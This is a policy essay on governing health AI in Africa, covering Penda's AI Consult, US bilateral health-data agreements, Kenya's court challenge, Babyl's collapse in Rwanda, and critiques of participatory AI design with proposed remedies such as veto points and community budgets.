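A cheaper trial could use a single team. Whenever nurses and developers wanted different things, the team would build both versions, provided both were safe, and randomly assign them to clinics. At Penda, for example, some clinics could have received a red alert for every gap in a patient's history and others only for missing vital signs. After 15 or 20 disagreements, the team could see how often the nurses' choices led to better care. Much of AI Consult's behaviour depends on written instructions to the model, so a second version of many features would take little work to build.

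Nurses may trust a tool more if they know that other nurses had real power over it, and this design would miss that benefit. The team could test for it separately by telling staff at a random half of the clinics, truthfully, how nurses had shaped the tool, and telling the rest only how it works. If the first group followed more of the good advice and no more of the bad, participation would have led them to trust the tool more, with good reason. If they followed more of both, learning about the other nurses' role would have made them less careful.

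## Keeping control after launch: money, models, data and exit

Even if nurses get every design choice they want in a workshop, they could still lose the tool a year later. They can decide in the workshop which warnings interrupt a visit, but not whether a foundation renews its grant, whether an American company keeps selling the model, or who may copy the clinic's records.

### Money

OpenAI funded the 2025 study that found fewer errors among clinicians with AI Consult, and it also supplied the model. Seven of the paper's 18 authors worked at OpenAI. Korom and colleagues disclose that the company took part in the analysis and reporting and chose the 108 doctors who rated the notes. Those doctors didn't know which clinicians had the tool, which limits the effect of any bias. Still, OpenAI had enough roles in the study that a later trial with a different funder, the Gates Foundation, was worth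 having.

The two funders have since become partners in Horizon1000, a $50 million programme announced in January 2026 to bring AI tools to 1,000 African primary-care clinics by 2028 (Cullinan, 2026, *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions*). It starts in Rwanda and will then expand to Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria, according to Medical Device Network.

The announcement came about a year after the United States shut down USAID, its aid agency. The cuts included over $800 million in health aid to Ethiopia, Kenya, Liberia, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda and Uganda, according to Human Rights Watch's *US: Global Health Aid Tied to Harmful Conditions* (2026). That is 16 times the budget of Horizon1000, which has at most $50,000 per clinic. The two sums serve different purposes, but a clinic that has lost its nurse gains little from software that advises nurses. The cuts also ended USAID's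 contract for the Demographic and Health Surveys, which had supplied basic figures on births, deaths and illness in about 90 countries. Developers can use such figures to check which groups their own data leaves out.

Penda is less vulnerable than most projects to losing donor funding. It sees more than 1,000 patients a day, so at the trial's figure of $0.04 per patient, the model costs roughly $15,000 a year. Insurers paid for 56% of the visits in the 2025 study and patients paid cash for the rest. Unlike a free chatbot for young women, Penda therefore has its own income and could probably keep the tool running without a donor.

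A contract can require a donor to give notice of a cut, though it can't force the donor to renew a grant. The wording varies across the health agreements that the United States has signed with African governments since the cuts. Human Rights Watch's *Human Rights Assessment of the 2025-2026 US Bilateral Health Agreements* (2026) found that in Ethiopia, Mozambique and Rwanda, American officials need only make their "best efforts" to give 180 days' notice of a reduction. Uganda got better terms, under which a funding cut should be a last resort, after a joint review and 180 days to fix the problem. A developer could ask its own funder for similar terms, plus a closing budget to move patients to another service.

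### The model

Penda doesn't own GPT-4o, the OpenAI model it chose for AI Consult, and can't stop OpenAI from retiring the model or raising its price. A price rise would be the smaller problem, because even if the price went up fivefold, Penda would pay about $75,000 a year. That is a lot for a clinic chain but probably not enough to end the project.

If OpenAI retired GPT-4o, Penda would have more work to do. It could give AI Consult's written instructions, which Korom and colleagues have published in full, to another company's model within days. But Penda tuned those instructions to GPT-4o, so doctors would have to check a fresh sample of the new model's warnings. A more capable model might not be a better replacement, because Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, and a model that reasons more deeply may answer too slowly.

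Open-weight models reduce this dependence. Their makers publish the parameters, so anyone can download a copy and run it on their own computers. Nobody can withdraw that copy, and patients' notes can stay on site. Google's open-weight MedGemma did about as well as larger models on the Kenyan nurses' questions. Devex's *GenAI for global health* describes many organisations experimenting with smaller models that could run on personal devices.

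Running a model locally also requires a server that can handle the busiest hour and someone to repair it if it fails overnight. AI Consult made over 8,000 requests a day during the study. Penda's clinics are in one city and share an IT team, but a rural district hospital might not have a spare server or anyone to maintain it. For many projects, the sensible compromise is to rent the stronger model and keep a tested open-weight model as a fallback.

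The contract for a rented model can fix the version and price for a period, require a year's notice before the model is retired, and forbid the supplier from training on patients' notes. Sixteen clinics have little power to demand such terms from OpenAI. A health ministry buying for a whole country has more, which is one argument for buying jointly.

### Consent and data that cross borders

Individual consent limited the data researchers used at Penda. Of the 52,409 visits eligible for the 2025 study, the researchers left out 11,664, more than a fifth, because the patients had not agreed to Penda's general consent form. That form covered research on records without names, and patients could withdraw until 15 days after the study ended. Individual consent lets a patient refuse to have her record used, but it doesn't let her negotiate a share in whatever researchers make from it.

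National law adds some protection. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 generally requires consent and proof of safeguards before anyone processes sensitive personal data abroad. But governments also make agreements about their citizens' data, and a project can't override those agreements through its consent forms.

The United States had signed health agreements with 34 countries by July 2026, 25 of them in Africa, according to the Center for Policy Impact's *Extractive Bilateralism*. The agreements offer money for HIV, malaria and other programmes, and partner governments promise to raise their own health spending. Human Rights Watch examined seven of the agreements and found that six require the partner government to negotiate broad data-sharing arrangements, with many details not yet settled. The wording is loose enough to cover individual records, including HIV status.

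At least nine African countries have also agreed to send data and specimens within five days of an American request, as Zimba (2026) reports in *Zambia to sign revised U.S. health deal*. The United States may pass them to up to ten American organisations to develop tests and treatments. The supplying country would have to pay for any resulting treatment, and would get it only after American needs had been met and if funds allowed.

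Ghana's data protection chief, Arnold Kavaarpuo, objected that the proposed terms covered dashboards, data models and data dictionaries as well as patients' records, and gave ten American entities access without Ghana's prior approval. He called this "outsourcing the health data architecture of the country to a foreign body". His remarks appear in *World Insights* (You, Gao and Xu, 2026), published by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, which has an interest in publicising complaints about American aid.

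Governments that resisted the terms had very different results:

| Country | Response to the American terms | Outcome reported by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Zambia | Held out over data, specimens and a link to its minerals | Signed on 8 October without the patient-data and specimen clauses; the US will pay $1.52 billion over five years |
| Zimbabwe | Walked away in February | The US announced in September that it had ended all health aid |
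| Ghana | Refused to sign in April | No money under the scheme |
| Namibia | Rejected some clauses, according to local media | The US is phasing out HIV funding, though neither government has publicly linked the two |

A government can win better terms, as Zambia did. Zimba's *US, Zambia sign $2.49B health financing pact* (2026) notes that Zambia is Africa's second-largest copper producer and will negotiate over minerals separately. Copper may have given it bargaining power that Zimbabwe and Ghana lacked, although both also have minerals. Outsiders will find it hard to check what Zambia gave up, because Public Citizen's *U.S. Bilateral Health Agreements* lists only an unsigned draft.

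### The court case in Kenya

Kenya signed its agreement on 4 December 2025, and opponents went to court within days. The High Court first suspended the transfer of medical and other sensitive personal data. On 19 December a second judge halted the whole agreement, according to JURIST's *Kenya dispatch* (2025). The challengers include Okiya Omtatah, a senator and activist, and the Katiba Institute, which works on constitutional law. They object to the privacy risks and to the government bypassing Parliament.

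The Court of Appeal lifted the December 19 order in May 2026 and gave its reasons in October. The judges said that people who depend on the programme for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria treatment could die if it stopped, according to allAfrica's *Kenya: Court of Appeal Clears Kenya-U.S. Health Deal* (2026). The government had estimated that about 1.4 million people were at risk. The court did not decide whether the agreement is lawful. It also noted that the High Court appeared to have issued orders in a separate petition, so the appeal ruling may not have removed every restriction on data transfers.

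Kenya's dependence on the money therefore helped keep the data terms in force before any court had ruled on them. It's hard to fault the judges, since HIV patients can't go without treatment while a court decides a constitutional case. But a legal right to stop a data transfer is much weaker when the same agreement pays for patients' treatment.

In late November, while the privacy case was still going on, the American envoy, Carla Benini, defended the deal by saying that the patient data are anonymised (The Rio Times, *US Envoy Defends Kenya Health Data Deal*, 2026). Anonymising helps, but a record without a name can still identify someone, such as a pregnant 15-year-old with HIV at a small clinic. It also doesn't settle who benefits, because a company can still develop a product from anonymous records.

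Human Rights Watch found a gap in the Kenyan agreement too. It applies Kenyan law and requires the data commissioner's approval for information the United States collects in audits, but the agreement doesn't extend those protections to the wider data sharing.

### What international law and the San Code can secure

All seven countries in the Human Rights Watch assessment are parties to the Nagoya Protocol, a treaty on sharing the benefits of genetic resources fairly. The treaty can cover a virus sample, but not a nurse's notes or a recorded question in Kinyarwanda. For those, benefit-sharing depends on the contract, which could give public clinics free use of any product built with their data, or give the clinic that supplied the data a share of the income.

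The San Code of Research Ethics goes further in one respect, because the people researchers study wrote the rules. Leaders of South Africa's !Xun, Khwe and ‡Khomani San communities issued it in 2017 with help from lawyers and a European research-ethics project. It was partly a response to a 2010 study that sequenced the genomes of San men from Namibia. The men had consented individually, but San leaders objected that nobody had consulted them and that the published material contained details they considered private and insulting.

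Under the code, researchers should act with respect, honesty, justice and fairness, and care. They should also follow its process, which is to bring their plans to the San Council before starting and discuss what the community will get in return. The code isn't law, and San communities enforce it mainly by refusing to work with researchers who ignore it.

Refusal works when a researcher still needs something from people, such as blood samples or new interviews, but it does much less against a company that already has a copy of the records. The San also had a council that could speak for them, whereas the 101 Rwandan community health workers who recorded questions for PATH's benchmark had no comparable body. They could form one or ask an existing association to negotiate, but the leaders of either might not represent everyone any better than a village chief does.

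### Exit: Babyl in Rwanda

Babylon Health, a British company, changed its telemedicine service to suit Rwandans. According to Amref's *A digital health service in Rwanda* (2019), it shortened the name to Babyl because people associated Babylon with a place of evil in the Bible. Few Rwandans had smartphones, so it made the service work on ordinary phones. Nurses made the first assessment instead of the AI system used in Britain. *Digital Primary Health in Rwanda* (Furere, Absolomon and colleagues, 2026) describes AI chatbots sorting patients by urgency, so the company may have added AI later.

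In 2020 the government signed a ten-year partnership with the company. By August 2023, Babyl had 2.4 million registered users, 3.5 million completed consultations and more than 600 staff, according to The EastAfrican's *UK firm Babylon's woes impact Rwandan healthcare* (2023). More than 80% of its clients belonged to the community-based health insurance scheme.

Babyl's care seems to have been good. *Babyl Paradox* (Vota, 2025) summarises a study in which people trained to act as patients with malaria or respiratory infections consulted both Babyl and ordinary clinics. Babyl's staff asked 60% to 100% more questions and ordered 70% fewer unnecessary laboratory tests than clinic staff did.

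None of this protected the service when its parent company, Babylon, ran out of money. Babylon had lost $221 million in 2022, and its American business closed in August 2023. That month Babyl's managing director, Shivon Byamukama, told The EastAfrican that operations were continuing "without interruption" while she looked for investors. A former employee told allAfrica that operations stopped around 7 September.

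After Babyl closed, its users had to go back to travelling to clinics and queuing there. Rwanda's Ministry of Health advised anyone who was ill to go to the nearest facility. The state had lost its partner less than four years into a ten-year agreement, and the staff had lost their jobs. News accounts of the closure don't cover what happened to users' medical records. The ministry now runs a Virtual Hospital that lets health facilities consult specialists by video, but patients have to reach a facility to use it, whereas Babyl's users could phone from home.

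Furere and colleagues attribute Babyl's end partly to problems such as delays, poor integration with health centres and the difficulty rural and older people had with the technology. Their 192 participants described these problems in detail, and their accounts would be useful to anyone rebuilding the service. But the interviews finished in January 2023, about eight months before Babyl closed, so they can't show why it closed. The insolvency of Babyl's parent company explains the timing much better.

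Vota blames foreign ownership for Babyl's collapse in Rwanda. A reader who seems to have worked for Babyl replied that the parent company had borrowed too much too early, and that telemedicine is hard to run at a profit. Both could be right, because a Rwandan-owned business wouldn't have collapsed with a British parent but would still have had to cover the cost of the calls. The Rwandan business's own accounts would help show whether it could have survived alone.

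More workshops with patients could not have prevented the closure, and a contractual promise of ten years' service is worth little once the company is insolvent. Protections have to be in place before the company fails. The ministry could receive regular copies of the records in a format that other software can read. The company could pay several months' running costs into an account that its creditors can't claim, and the contract could let the state take over the phone number, the software and the staff. These protections raise the price, and a government eager for a new service may be reluctant to ask for them.

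### Three questions for AI Consult

Nicholas Okumu, a Kenyan surgeon, proposes a three-question test for such projects in *The 3-question test African health AI fails quite often* (2026), an opinion piece in the Kenyan newspaper The Star. He asks who designed the tool, who owns the data and who is accountable when it fails. He had tried a foreign AI tool meant to write up his consultations, and it produced confident-sounding nonsense when a mother switched between Swahili and Sheng. He also writes that around 80% of AI health pilots in Africa never get beyond the pilot stage, but he names no source for the figure, and the test doesn't depend on it.

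AI Consult meets Okumu's design criterion because Penda's own quality team in Nairobi wrote the specification. Okumu wants an African clinician, patient advocate or frontline health worker present when the team defines the problem. His wording requires only one of the three, so a project can pass without involving any patients.

The result on data is mixed. Okumu objects when data leave the continent and African institutions get no equal rights to the resulting model. Penda keeps its records and instructions, and it used a general model instead of training a new one, so there was no new model to share. But the notes go to an American company's model, and 79 of the 108 doctors who rated them for the study were not from Kenya. A full answer requires knowing whether Penda's contract with OpenAI lets OpenAI keep or reuse the notes.

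Accountability is the weakest point. Korom and colleagues stress that the clinician makes every final decision. Okumu argues that if the only person who answers for a mistake is the local clinician, "the governance is a fiction". Penda takes some responsibility itself by investigating safety reports, including the death of the infant whose visit had produced several red alerts. It is much less clear what OpenAI would owe a patient harmed by a wrong reply. A contract could require the supplier to report known faults, help with investigations and pay part of any compensation.

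The test has no question about money or exit. Babyl had hundreds of local staff and a ministry as its partner, so it could have done quite well on the test and still have closed when it did. One of Okumu's model projects, on diagnosing colorectal cancer, has Kenyan principal investigators, but the US National Institutes of Health funds it. A fourth question would be who keeps the service going if the funder or supplier leaves.

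### Public money for shared systems

*Governments must fund data, standards and governance before scaling AI* (Nkosi, 2026) reports that Living Goods, a non-profit that supports community health workers, and the aid organisation CARE want governments to lead and fund the systems that health AI relies on. Donors often pay for pilots, but not for the maintenance, training and connections to other systems that a tool needs afterwards. If a ministry sets common formats for records, a new supplier can read its predecessor's records, which makes a failed company much easier to replace. Common systems also save money when many projects need the same thing. Vota cites a count of 738 digital health projects in sub-Saharan Africa over a decade, with a lot of duplication.

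Rwanda is the usual example. In *From Pilots to Scale*, Sands (2026) attributes the country's new Health Intelligence Centre to years of investment in such foundations. Sands heads the Global Fund, a large donor to African health programmes. A system that a ministry owns may still need donors to maintain it. Staffing is also a problem. Nkosi cites an assessment of 32 African countries which found that the health workforce was the weakest part of their digital systems.

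The strongest objection is that a ministry with a small budget may have better uses for the money. Living Goods and CARE partly agree, saying that in many places supervision and reliable medicine supplies would do more good than AI. But better records can help with both, even if the country never buys an AI tool.

Public ownership doesn't give everyone a say. In the Kenyan case, citizens are suing their government for leaving Parliament and the public out. A national system can also work best for city residents with good phones, as Babyl did. And a company in Nairobi can pay rural data workers as badly as a foreign company would.

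A government that holds more data is a threat to some people. Same-sex conduct carries a possible life sentence in Uganda, and many gay men there get HIV care from community organisations because they fear that public clinics will report them. Human Rights Watch found that the new American agreements send money only to governments, and governments that prosecute gay men are unlikely to fund the organisations that care for them. If the health ministry connects every clinic to one national record, a gay man may have more to fear from that record than from data on a server in California. Community organisations could keep their own files and send the ministry only totals, but they would need a funder other than the government.

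## Judging whether participation changed who holds power

A company can act on every comment that mothers make about its chatbot and still own the mothers' data and decide when to shut the service down. Some critics conclude that involving mothers in this way changes little. Others argue that it does harm, because the company can then tell a health ministry that mothers helped design the chatbot.

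### The critique in four steps

The harsher version goes like this:

1. Participants can change only what the developer opens to them.
2. The decisions that matter most, such as whether to build the tool and who owns the data, stay closed.
3. People who took part appear to have agreed to those decisions, which makes the decisions harder to contest.
4. Participation can therefore entrench the inequality between developers and the people their tools affect.

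Participation is weak when developers control the agenda and keep the biggest decisions for themselves, but people lose little except their time. It does harm only if the appearance of consent also makes it harder to object, and critics have less evidence for this effect than for their other claims.

The argument comes from development aid, where agencies had taken up participatory methods after complaints that foreign experts were planning everything. In their edited collection *Participation: The New Tyranny?*, Cooke and Kothari (2001) argued that these methods could lead to "the unjust and illegitimate exercise of power". Christens and Speer (2006), in *Tyranny/Transformation*, summarise the editors' three complaints: funders kept control while talking about participation; public meetings hid, and sometimes added to, the power that some local people had over others; and participation had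 become so popular that agencies hardly considered other methods.

Reviewers disagreed about the evidence. Christens and Speer credited the book's contributors with detailed accounts of fieldwork. In *Participation*, a review with the same title as the book, Knight agreed that there was a case to make but wrote that "this book fails to make it". Accounts of particular projects can show that participation sometimes hides control from above, but they can't show how often this happens.

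Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, applied the critique to AI and warned against "participation-washing". They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Participation as work includes labelling images or correcting a model's mistakes, which people often do without pay and sometimes without knowing it. The Rwandan community health workers who recorded benchmark questions without pay did this kind of work. Participation as consultation takes place in short projects such as workshops. Participation as justice requires a long partnership in which communities "co-determine if and how a model should be built", in the words of *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024).

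Sloane and colleagues doubt that a company can offer justice in this sense, partly because of scale. A software company makes money by selling the same product in many places without paying to develop it again for each one. If it designed a tool with nurses in Nairobi and then sold it to 1,000 clinics in four countries, it would know little about what nurses in the other three countries wanted, and asking them all would use up much of the money saved by reusing the tool.

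Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, are more hopeful. They want participation in AI to grow, but they quote a 1968 French poster that conjugates "to participate" from "I participate" to "you participate" and ends with "they profit". They warn that companies can take over the results of community projects, and that a company workshop can't replace democratic law. Six of the seven authors worked at Google or DeepMind, and the seventh did the research as a DeepMind intern.

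### Power outside the workshop

Developers usually decide what is open to discussion within a design project. In the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues studied, no participants could rule out AI. But people can also act outside a project, without developers inviting them.

In 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days, enough to build tools such as speech recognition. According to Birhane and colleagues, the community then kept the recordings away from companies and insisted that any technology built with them primarily benefit Māori people. The community could set these terms without a developer's permission because it held the recordings.

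*Narratives and Counternarratives on Data Sharing in Africa* (Abebe, Kingsley and colleagues, 2021) includes a fictional story about farmers who refused to give a researcher information about their soil because they feared the government would claim their land. The team interviewed ten African data experts and built its stories around problems that at least three of them had raised. The stories illustrate what can go wrong but don't show how common these problems are.

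Clinicians can also choose not to use a tool. Penda's clinicians often didn't use the first version of AI Consult, which probably helped persuade Penda to rebuild it. The new version ran automatically, so clinicians could still ignore its advice but could no longer decide when to ask for it.

Refusal works best when people have something the developer needs and can do without what the developer offers. The Māori community had the recordings and the skills to build its own tools. HIV patients in Kenya are in a much weaker position because the agreement that shares health data also pays for treatment. Elmqvist and colleagues cite a theory of "technologies of resistance", tools that help communities push back against AI systems when participation is missing or a company has co-opted it. Such tools would be little help to someone who depends on the service.

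Refusing to take part can also leave the design to outsiders. If Hausa-speaking nurses boycotted a chatbot, the company might train it on whatever Hausa text it could find online, with nobody to correct its mistakes. The nurses would have more influence if they stated their terms for returning or had an alternative of their own. Similarly, Eke and colleagues accept much of the criticism of Western frameworks in African scholarship on responsible AI, but want scholars to put more effort into building alternatives.

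Participants can often do more than the developer invites them to do, though mostly outside the workshop. To show that they also have this power inside it, researchers would need records of participants' objections leading a developer to reverse a decision it had never put up for discussion.

### Which decisions stay closed

Funding is the clearest example of a decision closed to participants. Abebe and colleagues cite research from Zambia, where outside funders provide up to 90% of health research funding and Zambian researchers have little room to negotiate. They also tell the story of a researcher who uses a foundation's grant to collect farmers' data on crops and livestock, then starts a company with the data. The project had no rules for how the data could be used after the grant ended, so there was no decision for the farmers to take part in.

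Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, looked for this pattern in 12 African projects that evaluated AI. For each one they asked who designed the evaluation and who controlled the computing, data, funding and access to models. In three projects that tested models, Africans led the design but outside organisations controlled the resources, and the researchers rated the African teams' independence as "partial". Only two projects, Sunbird AI in Uganda and SAfriSenti in South Africa, were rated "high", and in both the African team also controlled the resources.

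Adan and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions partly determine the result, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. They also treat grant money as under the evaluator's control, since the funder can't withdraw it at will during the project. Sunbird ran its study on a Hewlett Foundation grant, so someone who worries about dependence on foundations could reasonably rate it lower. SAfriSenti, which had no outside funding and relied on volunteers, would then be the only project rated "high".

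In one of the 12, a health project, the African participants had very little control. Hospitals in Algeria, Egypt, Ghana, Malawi and Uganda supplied fetal ultrasound scans for a study led from Barcelona. Ten clinicians and researchers from African institutions are co-authors credited with collecting the images, but none of them designed the evaluation or analysed the results. The study ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card, so a shortage of expensive computers can't explain their limited role.

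*Position* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) describes one exception, WeBuildAI, a project in which donors, volunteers, staff and receiving organisations together designed the algorithm that decides who gets donated food. When researchers tested it on past data, it gave higher priority to organisations in poorer communities than human-led methods had. The closest equivalent in health AI would be letting patients help set the rule for whom a nurse phones first.

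Which decisions matter most also depends on who is asked. A breastfeeding woman who wants to know whether she can take pills to prevent HIV probably cares more about getting the right answer than about who owns the model. Teams could test the claim that the most important decisions are closed to participants by having participants rank the decisions before each project starts, then recording which ones they were able to influence. If participants could usually influence the decisions they ranked highest, the claim would be wrong for those projects.

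### A better tool without more power

A safer or clearer tool is worth having even if the developer keeps all the power. Christens and Speer report a similar view among contributors to a 2004 collection of essays on development aid, edited by Hickey and Mohan. The contributors thought modest forms of participation might still be better than none, and wanted agencies to claim less for them.

There is some direct evidence from city planning that participation can improve an AI tool. Mushkani (2026), in *The urban right to AI*, worked for two years with 30 community organisations in Montreal and used their judgements to adjust a model that generates images of public spaces. When residents compared the adjusted model with the original, they preferred the adjusted one in 700 of 2,100 judgements and the original in 300, and had no preference in the other 1,100. Nobody has published a comparable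 test for an African health tool.

Birhane and colleagues add that some benefits of participation, such as new skills and a sense of empowerment, are gradual and hard to measure. They may be right, but a developer could use this to excuse any project that shows no results. A team that expects such benefits should say beforehand which changes it hopes to see, such as nurses questioning the next supplier about its error rates.

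None of this justifies saying that a community shares control when it has only helped to improve the product. That help is still useful work and can be described plainly, as in "Mothers tested the chatbot and we paid them."

### The decolonial critique

The decolonial critique tries to explain why the same decisions stay closed to participants in project after project. Its main concept is coloniality, which Eke and colleagues distinguish from colonialism, the direct foreign rule that ended with independence. Coloniality means the patterns of power and knowledge that outlasted that rule, such as the assumption that Western ideas of fairness or privacy apply everywhere.

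In *Decolonial AI*, Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) describe AI as having powerful centres that set the terms and poorer regions that supply data and cheap labour or serve as test sites. Their examples include Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that tested its tools in elections in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, intending to use them later in Britain and the United States. It chose these countries partly because their data protection laws were weaker. Mohamed and colleagues call this "ethics dumping", the practice of moving harmful or unethical research to places with fewer safeguards.

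This suggests asking of any health pilot whether the developer could have run it at home. AI Consult doesn't look like ethics dumping, because Penda seems to have started the project itself and patients could keep their records out of the 2025 study. It is harder to say who gained more from that study. Penda's clinicians made fewer errors in their notes, and OpenAI got published evidence that its model helps in a clinic.

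Mohamed and colleagues see co-development with communities as one way to shift power, and blame many failed development projects on paternalism and too much faith in technology. They also warn against dividing the world into "the West and the rest".

Adan and colleagues provide evidence for that warning in their study of three joint tests of AI models by an international network of government institutes. Kenya, the only African member, first annotated answers in Swahili and later wrote new tasks about fraud and phishing. There is no record that Kenya or Canada ran the models themselves. Colonial history may help explain Kenya's position but can't easily explain Canada's. How the leading institutes divided the work probably matters too, although either country may have preferred its role.

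### Whether taking part makes it harder to object

The claim that participation makes decisions harder to contest has a precedent in colonial Africa. In the 1920s, Britain governed much of its African empire through local chiefs. Birhane and colleagues argue that this gave colonial rule an appearance of participation while the chiefs enforced British orders. The comparison is limited because Britain, unlike a chatbot company, could also use force.

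Evidence from more recent projects supports the same conclusion. According to Christens and Speer, local people's participation in aid projects often lent credibility to decisions that agencies had already made. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) argues that participatory AI governance has become very good at documenting what communities want, but that those wishes don't limit what institutions do. To show that participation made a decision harder to stop, and didn't just fail to stop it, researchers would have to compare similar projects with and without participation.

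The Kenyan court case over health data partly supports the critics. If the government had held a few public hearings and changed nothing, it could have more easily answered the complaint that it left the public out.

Participation can also make it easier to object. A mother who attends meetings may learn who makes the decisions and meet other women with the same complaint. Chapters in the Hickey and Mohan collection argue that people who start by claiming a particular right can go on to demand wider rights as citizens, although this depends on the state responding to them.

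Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by showing people a chatbot's terms for using their data and telling a random half, truthfully, that mothers had helped design the chatbot. If fewer people in that half objected to the terms, the critics would have good evidence for their claim. If both halves objected equally, the claim would look much weaker. A longer study could compare how often former participants and their neighbours complain.

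Inequality can also grow within a community. Christens and Speer describe local people who learned what planners wanted to hear and used it to get jobs or payments, while the outsiders' money strengthened existing patrons. Abebe and colleagues cite a study of population surveys in Malawi in which researchers treated fieldworkers as easy to replace, even though they had the largest effect on the data. Handing control to "the community" may therefore mean handing it to a chief or a project manager. But a foreign company is even harder for local people to remove, so this risk doesn't justify leaving control with one.

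### Looking for a project that participants stopped

There appears to be no published case in which participants stopped or redirected a health AI project in Africa against the developer's wishes. Penda and Audere changed their tools after testing them with users, but neither is known to have resisted the changes.

Critics have forced organisations elsewhere to give up algorithms. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) describes some of these "victories from below", but also finds that critics often lack the power and information to hold an algorithm's owner to account. The closest example in African health is some governments' refusal to sign data agreements, but those disputes were between states, and patients had no vote on them.

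The lack of cases is only weak evidence that participants have no power, because teams rarely publish their failures and people may have wanted most of the tools that went ahead. In 2020, Sloane and colleagues proposed a searchable database of design failures, especially failures of participation. Funders could require every grantee to report whether participants asked to stop or redirect the project and what happened next.

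### Four remedies

Critics and reformers have proposed several ways to give people power that they keep after the workshop ends.

| Remedy | What it changes | What it costs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto points: a written right to block certain decisions, such as launch | The developer has to persuade participants before going ahead | Delays, and perhaps a missed grant deadline | The company ignores the veto or uses an exception |
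| Community-held budget | Participants can hire an adviser, call their own meetings or pay for something other than AI | Part of the grant, plus bookkeeping | A few local people take control of the money |
| Independent evaluators | Someone other than the developer chooses the tests and publishes the results | Skilled staff, access to the model and steady funding | Nobody has to act on the findings |
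| Enforceable right to take part | People can demand information and a hearing without an invitation | New rules, officials and court time | Cases take years, and educated people use the right most |

Exceptions can undermine a veto. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* discusses a law in Oakland, California, that gives residents a say over police surveillance technology. The law has an exception for "exigent circumstances", and its organisers saw at once that officials could use this exception to get around the law. A health ministry would also need an exception, for example to launch a tool during a cholera outbreak. That exception could expire after 30 days unless the community panel agreed to extend it.

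*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a "Participation Ledger" that records what people contributed and how it influenced the system. The ledger would stay in use when the supplier changes. It couldn't stop a launch, but a funder could use it to see if the company had overridden a veto.

A community budget could be fairly cheap. The Horizon1000 programme has at most $50,000 for each clinic, so 5% would be $2,500. Paying each member of a 12-person panel $10 for a monthly meeting would cost $1,440 a year, so the money would last about 21 months, with nothing left for an adviser. Ten clinics could pool their $25,000 and share an adviser. If the funder allowed it, a panel could also spend its budget on transport to the clinic, which a veto over software wouldn't let it do.

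Independent evaluation depends more on people than on computing power. Sunbird's study used about 20 hours on powerful processors, while the clinicians' answers for the Rwandan benchmark cost at least $20,000. Adan and colleagues recommend giving local evaluators direct access to models, the right to publish separately and funding that lasts several years. In one of the joint tests, the automatic scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. Evaluators who speak those languages would be well placed to notice this, but the leading institutes controlled the scoring. Evaluators can also only report faults, and a ministry or funder has to decide whether to withdraw the tool.

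The broadest proposal is the "right to AI" of Mushkani and colleagues. It builds on the "right to the city", the idea that residents should help shape the places where they live. Under a right to AI, people could influence a system's goals, data and acceptable risks, and challenge its mistakes. The proposal has four tiers. A company controls the system in the first two, treating people as customers in the first and taking some public advice in the second. The government has control in the third tier, and citizens have it in the fourth. For health care, Mushkani and colleagues suggest a hybrid in which communities set the goals and specialists handle the technical details. Under this hybrid, mothers and nurses could decide the pregnancy chatbot's alert threshold.

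Placing government control above company control assumes that the government answers to the people affected. This is a poor assumption for gay men in Uganda, whom the state can imprison. Other critics say that bodies made up of citizens may lack expertise or spread local prejudices. Mushkani and colleagues reply that mediation can limit this and that these bodies would work alongside national rules, but they do not say who would pay.

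A right also takes time to enforce, as the unfinished Kenyan court case shows. Contracts could be quicker, because a health ministry could set conditions in them without waiting for a new law. In his thesis, Mushkani proposes that cities do this in their contracts for AI systems, with conditions that include access for auditors and a date when the system ends unless the city renews it.

For a single pilot, I'd start by giving the panel a veto over the launch and any new use of the data, because this adds little burden unless the two sides disagree. The contract should specify what happens if the company goes ahead anyway. For example, the funder could hold back the final payment until the panel confirms that the company respected its decision.
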